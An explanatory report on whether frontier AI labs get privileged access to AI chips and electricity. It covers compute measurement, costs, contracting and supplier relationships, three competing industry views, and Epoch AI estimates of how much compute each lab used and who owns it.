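# Whether frontier AI labs hold privileged access to computing power and electricity

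## How AI developers obtain chips and electricity

Developing artificial intelligence takes very large amounts of specialised chips and the electricity to run them. Together these provide compute, the computing power developers use to do research, train models and run those models for users. The frontier labs, which develop the most capable models, are among the heaviest users of compute: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta Superintelligence Labs and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI). The five together probably had under half of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025, according to *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), an analysis by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the industry. Much of that share clearly comes from outspending everyone else. It is still an open question whether the labs also get chips and power on terms unavailable to other buyers willing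 to pay the same.

### What the chips do

AI labs use their chips for research, training and inference. Research includes running experiments at various scales, generating artificial data and testing ideas, most of which never reach a product. Training produces the model that the lab releases. Inference is running the finished model to respond to users. OpenAI used roughly half of its compute in 2025 for inference and the other half for research and training, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026).

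Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research and training compute in 2024, of which only about $500 million went to the final training runs for released models. Final runs also made up a minority of this spending at two much smaller Chinese developers, MiniMax (about 23%) and Z.ai (about 12%). A company that can rent enough chips for one large training run is therefore still far from able to work as a frontier lab does, because it also needs chips for the experiments before the run and for serving customers afterward.

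### Chips, gigawatts and dollars

Chip counts alone are a poor measure of computing power because one chip may do several times the work of another. Analysts therefore convert them to H100-equivalents, named after the Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users* (2026) divides the peak number of 8-bit operations (arithmetic on short, low-precision numbers) a chip can perform each second by the H100's 1,979 trillion, then multiplies the result by the number of chips. By this measure, Google's TPUv7 equals about 2.3 H100s and Amazon's Trainium2 about two thirds of one. These figures compare theoretical peak speeds, and the work a chip actually does also depends on memory, networking and idle time.

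Companies often describe their compute by the power it draws. A gigawatt is a billion watts, and OpenAI's 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025 would run about 1.5 million average American homes. A company that announces a "one-gigawatt" site may mean either IT power, which covers the chips, the rest of the server and the network equipment, or facility power, which adds cooling, lighting and electrical losses. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for its data-centre database assumes that facility power at peak is 1.2 times IT power at sites run by companies such as Google and Amazon, and 1.4 times elsewhere.

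Take one gigawatt of IT power and fill it with Nvidia's GB200 chips. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) gives each chip 2,090 watts, including its share of the surrounding equipment, and rates it at 2.53 H100-equivalents:

- 1,000,000,000 watts ÷ 2,090 watts per chip ≈ 478,000 chips
- 478,000 chips × 2.53 ≈ 1.2 million H100-equivalents

The site would need 1.2 to 1.4 gigawatts of supply at peak. If it were filled with older H100s, at 1,453 watts each, it would hold only about 690,000 of them. A site's power supply therefore indicates little about its computing capacity unless the age of its chips is also known.

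Epoch AI estimates that such a site costs $38 billion to build and equip, with $26 billion going to servers and networking and $12 billion to the building, land and utility works. A separate Epoch AI cost model spreads the capital over the life of the equipment and adds running costs, which gives about $8.5 billion a year for a large US owner drawing all its power from the grid. That annual total rises to about $13 billion if the servers are worn out or obsolete after three years.

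In the model, electricity costs roughly $0.6 billion a year, or 7% of the total annual cost, assuming a price of 8.34 cents per kilowatt-hour, average use at 71% of capacity and a 14% overhead for cooling and losses. Doubling the price of power would therefore raise the total by only about 7%, while leaving $26 billion of servers idle for lack of a power line would be far more damaging. Privileged access to electricity is thus less likely to show up in the price per kilowatt-hour than in who gets connected and when.

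### From the chip designer to the user

Nvidia designs the GB200 but owns no factories, and it relies heavily on TSMC, the Taiwanese chip manufacturer, to make its chips. The Henry Fund (2025), an investment fund at the University of Iowa, lists this dependence among the risks of holding Nvidia shares. Nvidia's rivals in chip design include AMD and two of its large customers, Google (which designs the TPU) and Amazon (which designs Trainium).

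The processor also needs high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips that sit beside it and feed it data. SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States make nearly all of this memory. A memory shortage can delay finished AI chips even when the processor factory has spare capacity.

Manufacturers, many of them Taiwanese, then assemble the chips into servers. In Nvidia's Blackwell generation, which includes the GB200, one liquid-cooled system connects 72 AI chips and 36 ordinary processors. Nvidia's direct customer is often one of these manufacturers or a distributor, so its sales alone often don't show who ended up with the chips. Nvidia estimates that 76% of its data-centre revenue from Taiwan-based customers in fiscal year 2026 was for end customers in the United States and Europe.

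The servers then go to a data centre, a building with heavy cooling equipment, backup generators and a nearby substation that lowers the voltage of incoming power. Putting delivered chips into service can take weeks or months. CoreWeave, a company that rents out AI chips, once needed about three months to install hardware and start earning from it, but later cut this to weeks. In early 2025, overheating racks kept many delivered GB200s out of service for months.

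A data centre gets its electricity from the grid or from on-site generators. On-site generators can get it running sooner, but Epoch AI finds that nearly every large site eventually connects to the grid. A lab can load a model onto the chips and answer users' questions only once the building, servers and power are in place.

### Who owns the chips and who uses them

Most of the world's AI compute belongs to the hyperscalers, the largest owners of data centres: Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*, they rent it to other companies, supply their own AI labs, and use it for products such as search and for choosing which ads people see. Oracle mainly rents its chips out, while Meta has used its own almost entirely in-house.

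A neocloud is a younger company, such as CoreWeave or Nebius, whose main business is renting out AI chips. Its customers include hyperscalers such as Microsoft, which rents compute from neoclouds and then rents it to its own customers.

Frontier labs get their computing power in different ways. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use. Google DeepMind and Meta Superintelligence Labs get an allocation from their parent companies, but have to compete for it with the parent's other businesses. About half of Google's AI compute in 2025 went to its cloud division. SpaceXAI uses the Colossus data centres near Memphis, Tennessee, which belong to its parent, SpaceX. Suppliers in this market often compete with their customers. SpaceX, for example, rents capacity at Colossus to Anthropic and has agreed to rent 110,000 chips to Google from October 2026, though both compete with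 its own lab.

### Owning, contracting and renting by the hour

A developer that owns its chips controls how they are used and does not risk a cloud provider renting them to someone else. But it must find the capital, the site and the power, and it bears the loss if the chips become obsolete sooner than expected. At $38 billion per gigawatt, few companies can afford this at the scale of a frontier lab.

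Most large developers without a wealthy parent company contract for computing power instead. In a long-term offtake contract, the customer agrees to take the whole output of a large block of chips, usually for four or five years. *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) reports that Anthropic owes Google, Amazon and Microsoft at least $276.2 billion whether or not it uses the capacity, although it pays only as they deliver it. Anthropic arranges compute 12 to 18 months before it becomes available, according to *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026). The supplier can borrow against the signed contract to fund construction.

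Some arrangements fall between owning and renting. Under a scheme called Anthropic Direct, Anthropic leases chips itself and has partners house them in dedicated buildings. Its chip leases with Broadcom run for five years, but some of its agreements for power and data centres run for 20, so those agreements will outlast several generations of chips.

The third way to obtain chips is to rent them by the hour. The customer pays for the time it uses and can stop whenever it likes, but it has no assurance that chips will be available later or that the price will stay the same.

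Flexibility of this sort usually costs more, even for large buyers. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) quotes Anthropic's statement that its short-term compute "currently costs significantly more" than comparable compute under its multi-year agreements. Those commitments were short, though not necessarily hourly. Anthropic is one of the largest buyers in the world and still paid a premium when it needed chips soon, so some of the price gap between labs and start-ups reflects shorter commitments rather than favouritism.

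### What counts as privileged access

Privileged access is access at a price, size, date or level of certainty that another buyer willing to pay the same cannot get. Four tests make this usable:

- Price: does the seller charge one buyer less than another for the same chips or power, over the same period and with the same commitment?
- Size: will the seller supply a large block to one buyer but not to another who offers the same rate for it?
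- Delivery date: of two buyers who order on the same day, does one get an earlier or firmer date?
- Refusal: does the seller turn away a buyer who offers the full price and equal security for payment?

The main uncertainty is whether capacity will be delivered on time. In Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky*, an analyst distinguishes capacity under contract from capacity that has its power and permits. Two buyers with the same contracted delivery date may have very different chances of receiving their capacity by then.

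The words "equal security" also matter, because a supplier about to spend billions on a building wants to know that its tenant will still be paying in year five. A supplier that asks a young company for a large deposit is protecting itself against a real risk. If it would refuse that company even with the whole rent in escrow, the obstacle is something other than price. Real cases are seldom this clear, partly because the parties keep most contract terms secret. The evidence is often a waiting time or a line in a financial filing, rather than two offers that can be compared directly.

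Three other advantages are easy to mistake for privileged access. Take two hypothetical developers, a large one called Alder and a small one called Birch.

The first advantage is having more money, which is different from having privileged access. For example, a cloud company might offer chips at $3 an hour to anyone who signs a three-year contract. Two hypothetical developers accept. Alder rents 100,000 chips, and Birch, which has less money, rents 500. Alder gets 200 times as much compute, but Birch could have rented more at the same rate if it had the funds. Alder would have privileged access if the cloud company had quoted Birch $4 an hour for an identical contract.

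A lab can also secure computing capacity by buying early. For example, in January Alder reserves half of a data centre that will open 18 months later. Birch asks for space a month before the opening and finds none left. If the data centre's developer would also have accepted a reservation from Birch in January, Birch was unlucky or planned badly. But if the developer showed the plans only to Alder, Birch could not have reserved early, and Alder's chance to do so was a privilege.

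Privileged access is hardest to distinguish from ordinary spending when a developer's parent company makes the chips. Suppose the parent of one developer, Alder, makes 100,000 chips, keeps 60,000 for Alder and sells the rest to anyone at one price. A rival developer, Birch, cannot buy the 60,000 at any price, which resembles a refusal to sell, but the parent paid to develop those chips and gives up a sale on each one it keeps. Google DeepMind is in a similar position. Epoch AI estimates that Google DeepMind's compute may cost under $1 per H100-equivalent hour, less than half the cloud price of Nvidia chips, because Google designs its own chips and pays no outside cloud company a profit. That estimate leaves out the rent Google could have charged someone else.

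A company that supplies computing power to its own AI lab gives that lab privileged access when it has also taken outside orders and, in a shortage, serves its own lab first. Forlini (2026) reports in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* that Anthropic warned investors that Amazon, Google and Microsoft could "prioritize their own compute needs" over those of a customer that competes with them.

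## Three views on whether the labs' access is privileged

Anthropic, then, fears being the customer who has to wait. Many smaller companies see Anthropic as the reason they are waiting.

People in the industry hold three views on whether the labs' access is privileged. The lock-up view is that a few labs and technology giants have taken so many chips and so much power that others cannot buy them at a reasonable price. The open-market view is that labs buy what anyone can buy, and get better terms by ordering early, ordering a lot and having good credit. The landlord view is that the privilege belongs to cloud owners and chip suppliers, and that independent labs such as OpenAI and Anthropic are their tenants. Nearly everyone who argues about this sells chips, rents them out or wants cheaper ones, which may bias their views.

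### The lock-up view

Anjney Midha, a former partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, accuses the world's wealthiest companies of "hoarding the infrastructure for themselves". "Some companies just can't get the computing power they need," he says in The Star's *Startup raises US$1.3bil for an AI ‘grid’* (2026), a reprint of a New York Times article. His company, Amp, has raised more than $1.3 billion to buy computing power from data-centre operators and share it among start-ups, universities and others.

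Periodic Labs, a start-up that builds AI for scientific discovery, is a member of the pool. Its chief executive, Liam Fedus, says that it would struggle to get enough compute alone and that sellers take pooled demand far more seriously. If he is right, ten start-ups ordering together can get chips that none of them could get alone at the same rate.

Some start-ups have also reportedly faced something close to refusal when seeking chips. Perloff writes in *Nobody is Immune From the Nvidia GPU Crunch* that start-ups have had trouble getting Nvidia chips from AWS, Amazon's cloud business, sometimes because AWS offers them only in packages that cost too much. An executive at one small start-up told Perloff that an Nvidia representative had suggested renting spare chips from a facility associated with the Qatari government.

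Digital Today, a South Korean technology news site, relays a more direct claim from the US outlet The Information that cloud providers are limiting the chips available to smaller customers as demand from labs such as Anthropic rises. A provider that caps a small customer's order is turning down revenue, but it could have an ordinary reason, for example if the customer wants three months and the lab will sign for five years.

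The usual explanation is that the big buyers reserved supply early. A former infrastructure manager at Amazon argues in Forward Future, a newsletter, that hyperscalers and frontier labs secured most of Nvidia's future output years ahead, with capacity booked through 2027. A company founded in 2026 was too late to reserve that capacity. Epoch AI thinks Anthropic and OpenAI are the most likely cause of the tight supply in early 2026 and of a rise of about 30% in hourly chip prices. However, large purchases can raise prices without shutting other buyers out.

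Midha sells a remedy for the problem he describes. He is also an early investor in Anthropic, as Gardizy reports in *Early Anthropic Investor Develops a ‘Grid’ for AI Servers*. The progress of his company, Amp, counts against his argument. According to Sources' *The 'AI Coachella' prof's plan for the data center backlash*, Amp already had thousands of chips running in the spring of 2026 and expected several hundred megawatts by the end of the year. Three hundred megawatts of IT power would run about 143,000 of Nvidia's GB200 chips. A young company could hardly have found that much capacity in a closed market, although Amp is unusual for a start-up in having cloud providers among its investors.

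The labs are short of chips too. The investor Tomasz Tunguz quotes OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, on projects OpenAI is not pursuing "because we don't have enough compute". OpenAI could still be crowding others out, but "hoarding" suggests chips held in reserve, which Friar does not describe. Amp itself estimates that 30% to 40% of the computing capacity inside independent AI labs is idle, which suggests that these smaller labs share capacity poorly as well as lacking chips.

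### The open-market view

Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, is the most prominent defender of the open-market view. "We allocate fairly," he told investors on a call in February 2024 (Robison 2024, *Customer demand for Nvidia chips is so far above supply*). He also said on the call that the large cloud companies, then 40% of Nvidia's data-centre business, had a clear view of its coming products, including timing, quantities and allocation. If smaller customers did not get the same information, the cloud companies could plan buildings around chips that others did not yet know about.

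Huang gave a fuller account in an April 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. As he describes it, the process works like this:

1. Nvidia and its customers draw up forecasts together, because both chips and data centres take a long time to build.
2. The customer places a purchase order. Without one, it has no place in the queue.
3. Nvidia fills orders "first in, first out".
4. If a customer's data centre is not ready, Nvidia may serve someone else first, to keep its own output moving.

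Huang said Nvidia never sells to the highest bidder and keeps to a quoted price even when demand soars. He said it would accept an order for $100 billion of equipment or for a single rack. Earlier in the interview, in The Transcript Desk's *Jensen Huang*, he said anyone who can operate Nvidia's systems can buy them.

Taken at face value, this leaves little room for favouritism on price. But when demand exceeds supply and the seller will not raise its price, buyers compete on time instead, so the fourth step matters a great deal. Suppose Birch, the small developer from the earlier examples, orders in January for a building that will get power in December, and Alder, the large one, orders in March for a building that is ready now. Nvidia may ship to Alder first without favouring it. Any privilege would then lie in how Alder got its building and power so soon.

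By August 2026 Huang was saying that supply would stay short until at least January 2028, the end of Nvidia's fiscal year 2028. SiliconANGLE's *Five thoughts on Nvidia's quarter* (2026), by the analyst Zeus Kerravala, reports that customers' forecasts implied Nvidia's revenue could double in the coming year, while supply allowed growth of about 70%. That would leave about 15% of demand unfilled, or less if some customers are ordering more than they need as a precaution. Huang said Nvidia had published the forecast so that "everybody sees the same view", which partly answers the worry about private briefings.

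Nvidia also sells widely, with customers other than the hyperscalers bringing in $40 billion of its $89 billion in data-centre revenue that quarter. This is weaker evidence of newcomers' access to chips than it seems, because the group includes neoclouds, some of which rent their chips to hyperscalers and frontier labs.

Nvidia has a commercial reason to want new customers, since Google and Amazon design chips that compete with its own. An executive at Lambda, a cloud company, says in The Information that Nvidia also wants to do business with "the next Anthropic and OpenAI". That seems right given Nvidia's incentives, though Lambda depends on Nvidia and so has a reason to say it.

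Kerravala advises buyers to commit for several years, name exact quantities and agree in advance which older chip or other region they would accept instead. In a shortage, he thinks, a firm contract is worth far more than a small discount. Roman Chernin, a co-founder of the neocloud Nebius, recalled at a panel hosted by The Information that in an earlier shortage some start-ups signed for three or four years without knowing whether they would survive that long. The Information's *AI Inference Startups Are Quietly Buying Their Own Chips* describes companies that used to rent all their capacity but now buy some of their own hardware because capacity has become harder to get.

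In July 2026 Nvidia offered AI clouds revenue-sharing and credit support, which opened its chips to start-ups that could not previously afford them, according to *Nvidia offers AI startups compute now, payment later* (Stanciuc, 2026). The offer fits the open-market view insofar as the obstacle was credit. Within weeks, however, Nvidia reportedly paused parts of the programme for fear of antitrust scrutiny, as Forward Future notes. A market in which start-ups need the dominant chip seller to vouch for them is not very open, and the landlord view starts from that dependence.

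### The landlord view

Some of the best evidence for the landlord view comes from Huang. In the Patel interview, he regrets that Nvidia did not invest in Anthropic when it first needed billions of dollars from a supplier, and says Anthropic went elsewhere as a result. He had assumed that labs could raise the money from venture capitalists, but now thinks no venture firm would have put in $5 billion to $10 billion. Nvidia has since reportedly invested up to $30 billion in OpenAI and $10 billion in Anthropic. If Huang's history is right, neither lab could have reached its present size as an ordinary customer, without a supplier's backing.

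Huang says that CoreWeave, a neocloud, would not exist without Nvidia's help. In Sequoia Capital's *Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis*, Dylan Patel, who runs a chip research firm and is not the podcaster, argues that Huang is funding such companies to create a "multipolar world", with many buyers instead of a few strong ones. Huang answers that Nvidia does not pick winners, and that when it invests in one model developer, it invests in all of them. He also says that neoclouds come to Nvidia for help and must bring a business plan and expertise. But Nvidia still decides which plans are good enough.

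Suppliers can also benefit from a shortage that hurts their customers. PC Gamer reports that Huang told an audience "the fact that everything is scarce is fantastic for us". He reasoned that a memory maker will build a factory if Nvidia promises to use the output. A lab that rents its computers cannot offer a memory maker a similar promise.

Judging by their accounts, the labs look like tenants of their compute suppliers. About 81% of OpenAI's cost of revenue went to Microsoft, its largest compute supplier and an investor in it, according to Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*. Kahn (2026) points out in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that Anthropic must honour its cloud commitments while its own customers can leave at any time. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, puts those commitments at roughly $800 billion, against $131 billion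 on hand. Commitments this large also put the suppliers at risk. Anthropic can pay most of that sum only out of future revenue, and if the revenue does not come, its suppliers will be left with buildings full of ageing chips and no customer for them.

Owners of computing power sometimes turn labs away. Anthropic is one of the best-funded buyers in the world, but when its chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked its rival Meta for computing power, Meta declined, according to *硅谷AI现状*, an article on the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻. Anthropic bought from SpaceX, another rival, instead. Epoch AI reports that Anthropic agreed to pay SpaceX up to $15 billion a year, which is more than Anthropic spent on compute in all of 2025 and possibly well above the usual rate.

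Working for an owner does not guarantee access to chips either. *The Desperate Hunt for AI Computing Power Is Upending Silicon Valley* (Clark, Woo and colleagues, 2026) reports that Google paid $2.7 billion in 2024 to bring back the researcher Noam Shazeer. Less than two years later, the company cut the computing power of one of his teams in favour of another project, and he left for OpenAI.

The main objection is that the labs rent computing power from several companies. In the Morningstar discussion, an analyst says Anthropic has more room for error than a smaller lab because it deliberately spread its compute across Amazon, Google, Microsoft, SpaceX and others. OpenAI has also added Google and Amazon as suppliers. In January 2025, a US Federal Trade Commission staff report on AI partnerships examined dependence on a single cloud partner, but that description fits both labs less well now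 than it did then.

### What each view predicts

| | Lock-up | Open market | Landlord |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prices | Small buyers pay more than labs for an identical contract, or get no quote | An identical contract costs everyone about the same; discounts follow length, size and credit | Independent labs pay well above what owners' own labs pay, and suppliers' profits rise |
| Refusals | Sellers turn away small buyers who offer full price and security | Sellers turn away late orders and weak credit | Owners turn away anyone, labs included, when they want the chips themselves |
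| Waiting times | Labs overtake earlier orders | Order date and a ready site set the wait | Owners' own projects go first |
| Newcomers | They stay small however much they raise | With enough money they reach scale in the time it takes to build | They reach scale when a supplier backs them |

High rental prices do not show whether the labs have privileged access, because any shortage raises prices. Whether newcomers can get chips is better evidence. The strongest example for the open-market view is SpaceXAI, which began as xAI in 2023 and had about 550,000 H100-equivalents in Memphis by the end of 2025. But Elon Musk founded it and, according to Huang, Nvidia helped it operate the systems. A better test would be whether a well-funded company with no famous owner and no supplier among its shareholders could rent 50,000 chips.

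### Where the views part

All sides accept that chips are scarce. They disagree about how long the shortage will last and whether other buyers could have placed the large orders now in the queue. Huang says no bottleneck in chip production lasts more than two or three years once suppliers see the demand. Bank of America analysts, cited by The Decoder, expect demand to exceed supply through at least 2029. A temporary queue would harm newcomers much less than one that re-forms with each generation of chips.

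Rental terms have become stricter, and people disagree about why. CoreWeave now requires smaller customers to sign for three years instead of one. Some clouds want up to 30% of the contract's value in advance, or a guarantor, according to 华尔街见闻. In December 2026 Aran Khanna of Archera, which helps firms manage cloud costs, was still describing multi-year chip commitments as something AI forces on buyers, in Stevens (2026), *Cloud cost management gets insurance backing in the AI era*. On the open-market view, these terms protect suppliers against tenants who may go bankrupt, while founders who hold the lock-up view see them as a barrier that keeps start-ups out. Checking whether start-ups that met the terms in full got the chips would show which view is right.

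People who agree on the facts still disagree about supplier finance. Nvidia's investments and guarantees could be help that any credible company can get, a head start for companies already in favour, or a way for Nvidia to control both groups. The answer depends largely on what happens to applicants Nvidia turns down, including whether other lenders will fund them.

Huang considers power a harder limit than chips. J.J. Kardwell, chief executive of the cloud company Vultr, said in the spring of 2026 that buyers had already claimed the power available through the end of the year. Nvidia has secured 4.25 gigawatts at one SoftBank Energy campus for OpenAI alone, and it is unclear whether it would do that for a customer without OpenAI's standing. But the largest AI companies also face delays from permitting and from shortages of equipment and labour, as Bryant (2026) describes in *The AI giants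 are facing a severe case of financial indigestion*. Contrary Research, an investment research group, points to idle power at industrial sites, often only a few megawatts each, that hyperscalers ignore. A company could serve models to users from such sites, but they would be of little use to one that needs tens of thousands of chips in one place.

The last disagreement is over whether this access decides who leads in AI. Dwarkesh Patel asked Huang whether it would be dangerous for Chinese labs to have the chips to train a model like Mythos, Anthropic's strongest at the time. Huang said Anthropic had trained it on a "fairly mundane" amount of fairly ordinary hardware, which China already has in abundance. When Patel objected that every American lab names compute as its bottleneck, Huang repeated that China already has plenty. Huang was arguing against limits on selling Nvidia's chips to China,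 and saying that a few more chips make little difference helped his case.

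## How much compute the labs use and who owns it

Companies publish few of the figures that would show who is short of compute. OpenAI is the only frontier lab that has disclosed its capacity over several years, and it did so in gigawatts rather than chips. The most detailed public numbers for the other labs come from Epoch AI, which estimated in September 2026 how much compute each of the five labs was using at the end of 2025.

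### Estimates for the five labs

Epoch AI counts all the compute a lab has available, whoever owns the chips and whether or not they are in use. The figures below are in H100-equivalents, and those for 2024 are rougher.

| Lab | End of 2024 | End of 2025 | 90% range for 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 386,000 | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 |
| Google DeepMind | 420,000 | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 |
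| Anthropic | 209,000 | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 248,000 | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 |
| SpaceXAI | 203,000 | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 |

The central estimates for 2025 add up to about 6.1 million, roughly four times the total a year earlier. OpenAI may have been narrowly ahead, but its range overlaps so much with Google DeepMind's that either could have led.

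The ranges come from a Monte Carlo model. Epoch AI (2026) picks a plausible value for each uncertain input, calculates the total, and repeats this many times. It then reports the median and the range that contains 90% of the results. A narrow range therefore means that the inputs seem well known, though some of them are guesses.

Epoch AI bases its estimate for OpenAI on the 1.9 gigawatts the company disclosed. It converts that power into chips by assuming that the chips OpenAI added each year matched the mix Nvidia was selling at the time. Epoch AI gives a 90% chance that OpenAI meant IT power. If OpenAI meant facility power, the total could be up to 30% smaller. As a check, Epoch AI made a second estimate from the $16.3 billion that OpenAI reportedly spent on cloud compute in 2025. That gave 1.64 million, 6% lower than the power-based estimate. The two methods agreed less well for 2024,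 when the spending method gave 506,000 and the power method gave 384,000.

The evidence on Anthropic is weaker. Its figure of 1.4 gigawatts comes from a memo OpenAI wrote for its own investors, and OpenAI had an obvious interest in making a rival look small. About half of that power probably ran Amazon's Trainium2 chips, which do less work per watt than Nvidia's newest. Blending the chip types gives:

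- 1,377 megawatts × 865 H100-equivalents per megawatt ≈ 1.19 million

Raising Trainium2's share of the power from 20% to 80% lowers the estimate by only 15%, so the mix of chips matters little. Anthropic's spending is harder to reconcile with the memo. The company reportedly paid 42% as much as OpenAI for cloud compute in 2025, yet according to the memo it had about three quarters of OpenAI's power. Anthropic may have added most of its chips late in the year, or paid less for them. A total far below the estimate is unlikely, because a single Amazon campus in Indiana, built for Anthropic, held about 470,000 H100-equivalents, and Anthropic rented many other chips elsewhere.

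SpaceXAI's chips are the easiest to count because most of them were in two campuses near Memphis that SpaceX has described in securities filings. The main uncertainty is whether part of a second batch of 110,000 chips was already running in December 2025, which Epoch AI gives a one-in-three chance. Epoch AI's documentation lists a slightly higher total for the lab, 635,000.

Google DeepMind and Meta Superintelligence Labs have the widest ranges of estimated compute. Outsiders can estimate how many chips Google and Meta own, but neither company discloses how many go to its lab.

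### The labs' share of the world total

Chip companies had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, but some of those chips were still in transit, in storage or awaiting installation. Nobody publishes the average delay. Epoch AI considers two cases:

- If chips take one quarter to start work, about 16 million were running, and the labs' 6.1 million made up 38%.
- If chips take two quarters, about 12 million were running, and the same 6.1 million would be 51%.

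The 51% is too high, however, because a longer delay would also leave Google and Meta, and therefore their labs, with fewer working chips. Lowering those two estimates to match brings the five labs to about 5.6 million, or 47%. The share gets back to half only if one also counts the chips on which Microsoft runs OpenAI's models for its own customers, which could equal a quarter of OpenAI's fleet. The labs' share is probably under half, but this is uncertain, because it could be over half if several of the central estimates are too low at once.

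Much of the rest has little to do with chatbots. Meta, for example, uses AI to recommend posts and videos, and credits these recommendations with much of a 30% rise in the time people spend on Instagram videos. Smaller developers train and run their own language models, and many companies run open-weight models, which anyone can download. Other chips generate images and audio or work on biology and robotics.

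Of the world's 16 million working H100-equivalents, the five labs accounted for 6.1 million. Google's other internal uses accounted for about 0.7 million, Meta's recommendations and advertising for about 0.8 million, and chips owned in China for about 0.8 million. By this rough estimate, about 7.5 million, nearly half the total, were left for everyone else, including Microsoft's and Amazon's own products.

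This counts against the strongest version of the lock-up view, that a few labs have already taken most of the chips. But customers have reserved much of the remaining compute under long cloud contracts. A start-up cannot get chips that another company has reserved until 2029 just by offering today's going rate.

### Who owns the chips

Ownership is much more concentrated than use. Epoch AI calculates that the five hyperscalers owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026), Google had about 5 million H100-equivalents, a quarter of the total, and almost 4 million of those were its own TPUs. Meta owned about 2.3 million, more than OpenAI used.

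OpenAI and Anthropic together used about 2.9 million and owned very few. Global Data Center Hub reports that Anthropic spent $482 million on property and equipment in the first half of 2026 and, by the end of June, had signed $321.4 billion of leases that had not yet started. At $38 billion per gigawatt, $482 million would build and equip about 13 megawatts of data center capacity.

These ownership figures are estimates too. Nvidia says its largest cloud customers account for about half of its data-centre revenue but doesn't name each company's share. Epoch AI divides the revenue using analysts' estimates and each company's capital spending. It puts Microsoft at about 21% of Nvidia's data-centre sales in 2025, Meta at 13%, and Amazon and Google at about 9% each. It is less sure about Oracle, which few analysts cover.

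The method also assumes that hyperscalers pay Nvidia slightly less per chip than the average customer. Such a discount gives them an advantage, but it is privileged access only if Nvidia would refuse it to another buyer placing an equally large order.

Chinese companies together owned about 1 million H100-equivalents, which is just over 5% of the world total and less than Anthropic alone was using. Their share has been falling. Huawei has overtaken Nvidia as the main source of China's computing power, measured by rated speed, after Nvidia's official exports paused.

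The Chinese figure leaves out smuggled chips and chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. The researchers Grunewald and Fist estimate that smugglers brought more than 100,000 Nvidia A100s and H100s into China in 2024. That many chips would raise the Chinese total by a tenth at most. Later reports describe further shipments worth several billion dollars. Smuggling on this scale would not close a gap of many millions of chips, but there is no good public count of the rented ones.

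Huang's claim that China already has plenty of compute is therefore partly right. With a million H100-equivalents, one lab could do dozens of training runs the size of GPT-4's at once, so a Chinese developer with a large share of the country's total could train a large model. But China's chips are spread across many companies, which also need them for experiments and for serving users, and each of the top four American labs had about as many chips as all of China.

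### How Google and Meta divide their chips

Google's lab is often said to have the best supply of compute in the industry, because its parent owns the most. The half that goes to Google's cloud division is not all lost to the lab, since some of it runs Gemini, DeepMind's family of models, for business customers. Epoch AI estimates the lab's share by adding two pieces:

- Cloud: 50% of Google's compute × 35% for DeepMind's models = 17.5%
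- Everything else: 50% of Google's compute × 57% for DeepMind = 28.5%

Together they make 46% of about 3.4 million working H100-equivalents, which gives the 1.58 million in the table. Google has not disclosed the 35% or the 57%, and both involve guesswork. DeepMind's true share could be anywhere from a third to two thirds. One clue is that Alphabet, Google's parent, spent $16.8 billion in 2025 on a category that is mostly shared AI research, while OpenAI spent $19 billion on research and development that year. Since Google's chips cost it less, DeepMind could have had more compute for research than OpenAI did.

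Google's researchers still have to compete for chips. In The Star's *Google’s own AI researchers jockey for access to its computing* (2026), a reprint of a Bloomberg article, the AI researcher Oren Etzioni says that the lab, the search business and cloud customers all want every TPU. Google Cloud had more than $460 billion of signed work still to deliver, and Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said the company was short of compute in the near term. He also said that leaders make sure DeepMind has what it needs to build its best models.

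That priority seems to cover Gemini much more than other research. Andrew Dai, a former researcher at the lab, left to found a start-up after deciding that he would never get enough compute at Google to improve how models understand images. He says that Google paused some research projects for about three months in 2024 because of one large training run, and that some people gave up their work. Google Brain, which merged with DeepMind in 2023, used to give each researcher credits to spend in an internal market for chips. Colleagues pooled their credits, and some borrowed from teammates who were on holiday or asleep.

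The reported cut to the compute of one of Noam Shazeer's teams fits this pattern, although compute may not have been his only reason to leave. Axios' *AI lab musical chairs hits Google the hardest* (2026) includes his June 2026 move to OpenAI in a flurry of departures across the major labs. An unnamed engineer told Fortune (2026) that Google usually responds to underperformance with a reorganisation and a "reallocation of compute". In August 2026, SemiAnalysis, Dylan Patel's research firm, named "poor compute allocation" as one reason for what it saw as DeepMind's decline. Google says it has a "rigorous, ongoing process" for directing compute to its most important priorities.

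Most of these complaints come from people who left, some of whom now run companies that compete with Google for staff. One of them, Anna Goldie, says that Google offered her more compute to stay. She left, co-founded Ricursive Intelligence, raised $335 million and found about as much compute from several sources outside Google. The Star also quotes Dai as saying that a start-up which pays for a year of compute will get it, whereas a manager at Google can take it away. A research team of that size could therefore buy about as much compute as it would get inside Google, the largest owner of AI chips, and be more certain of keeping it. A company trying to match a whole frontier lab would need far more, so these cases show little about access at that scale.

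Google's shortage also affects its customers. *Google is rationing Gemini access to Meta* (Constantin, 2026), citing the Financial Times, reports that Google limited Meta's use of Gemini in June 2026 because demand exceeded its capacity. Meta told its staff to conserve tokens, the small units of text AI companies use to measure usage. Lack of money is very unlikely to have been the obstacle, since Meta is among the richest companies in the world.

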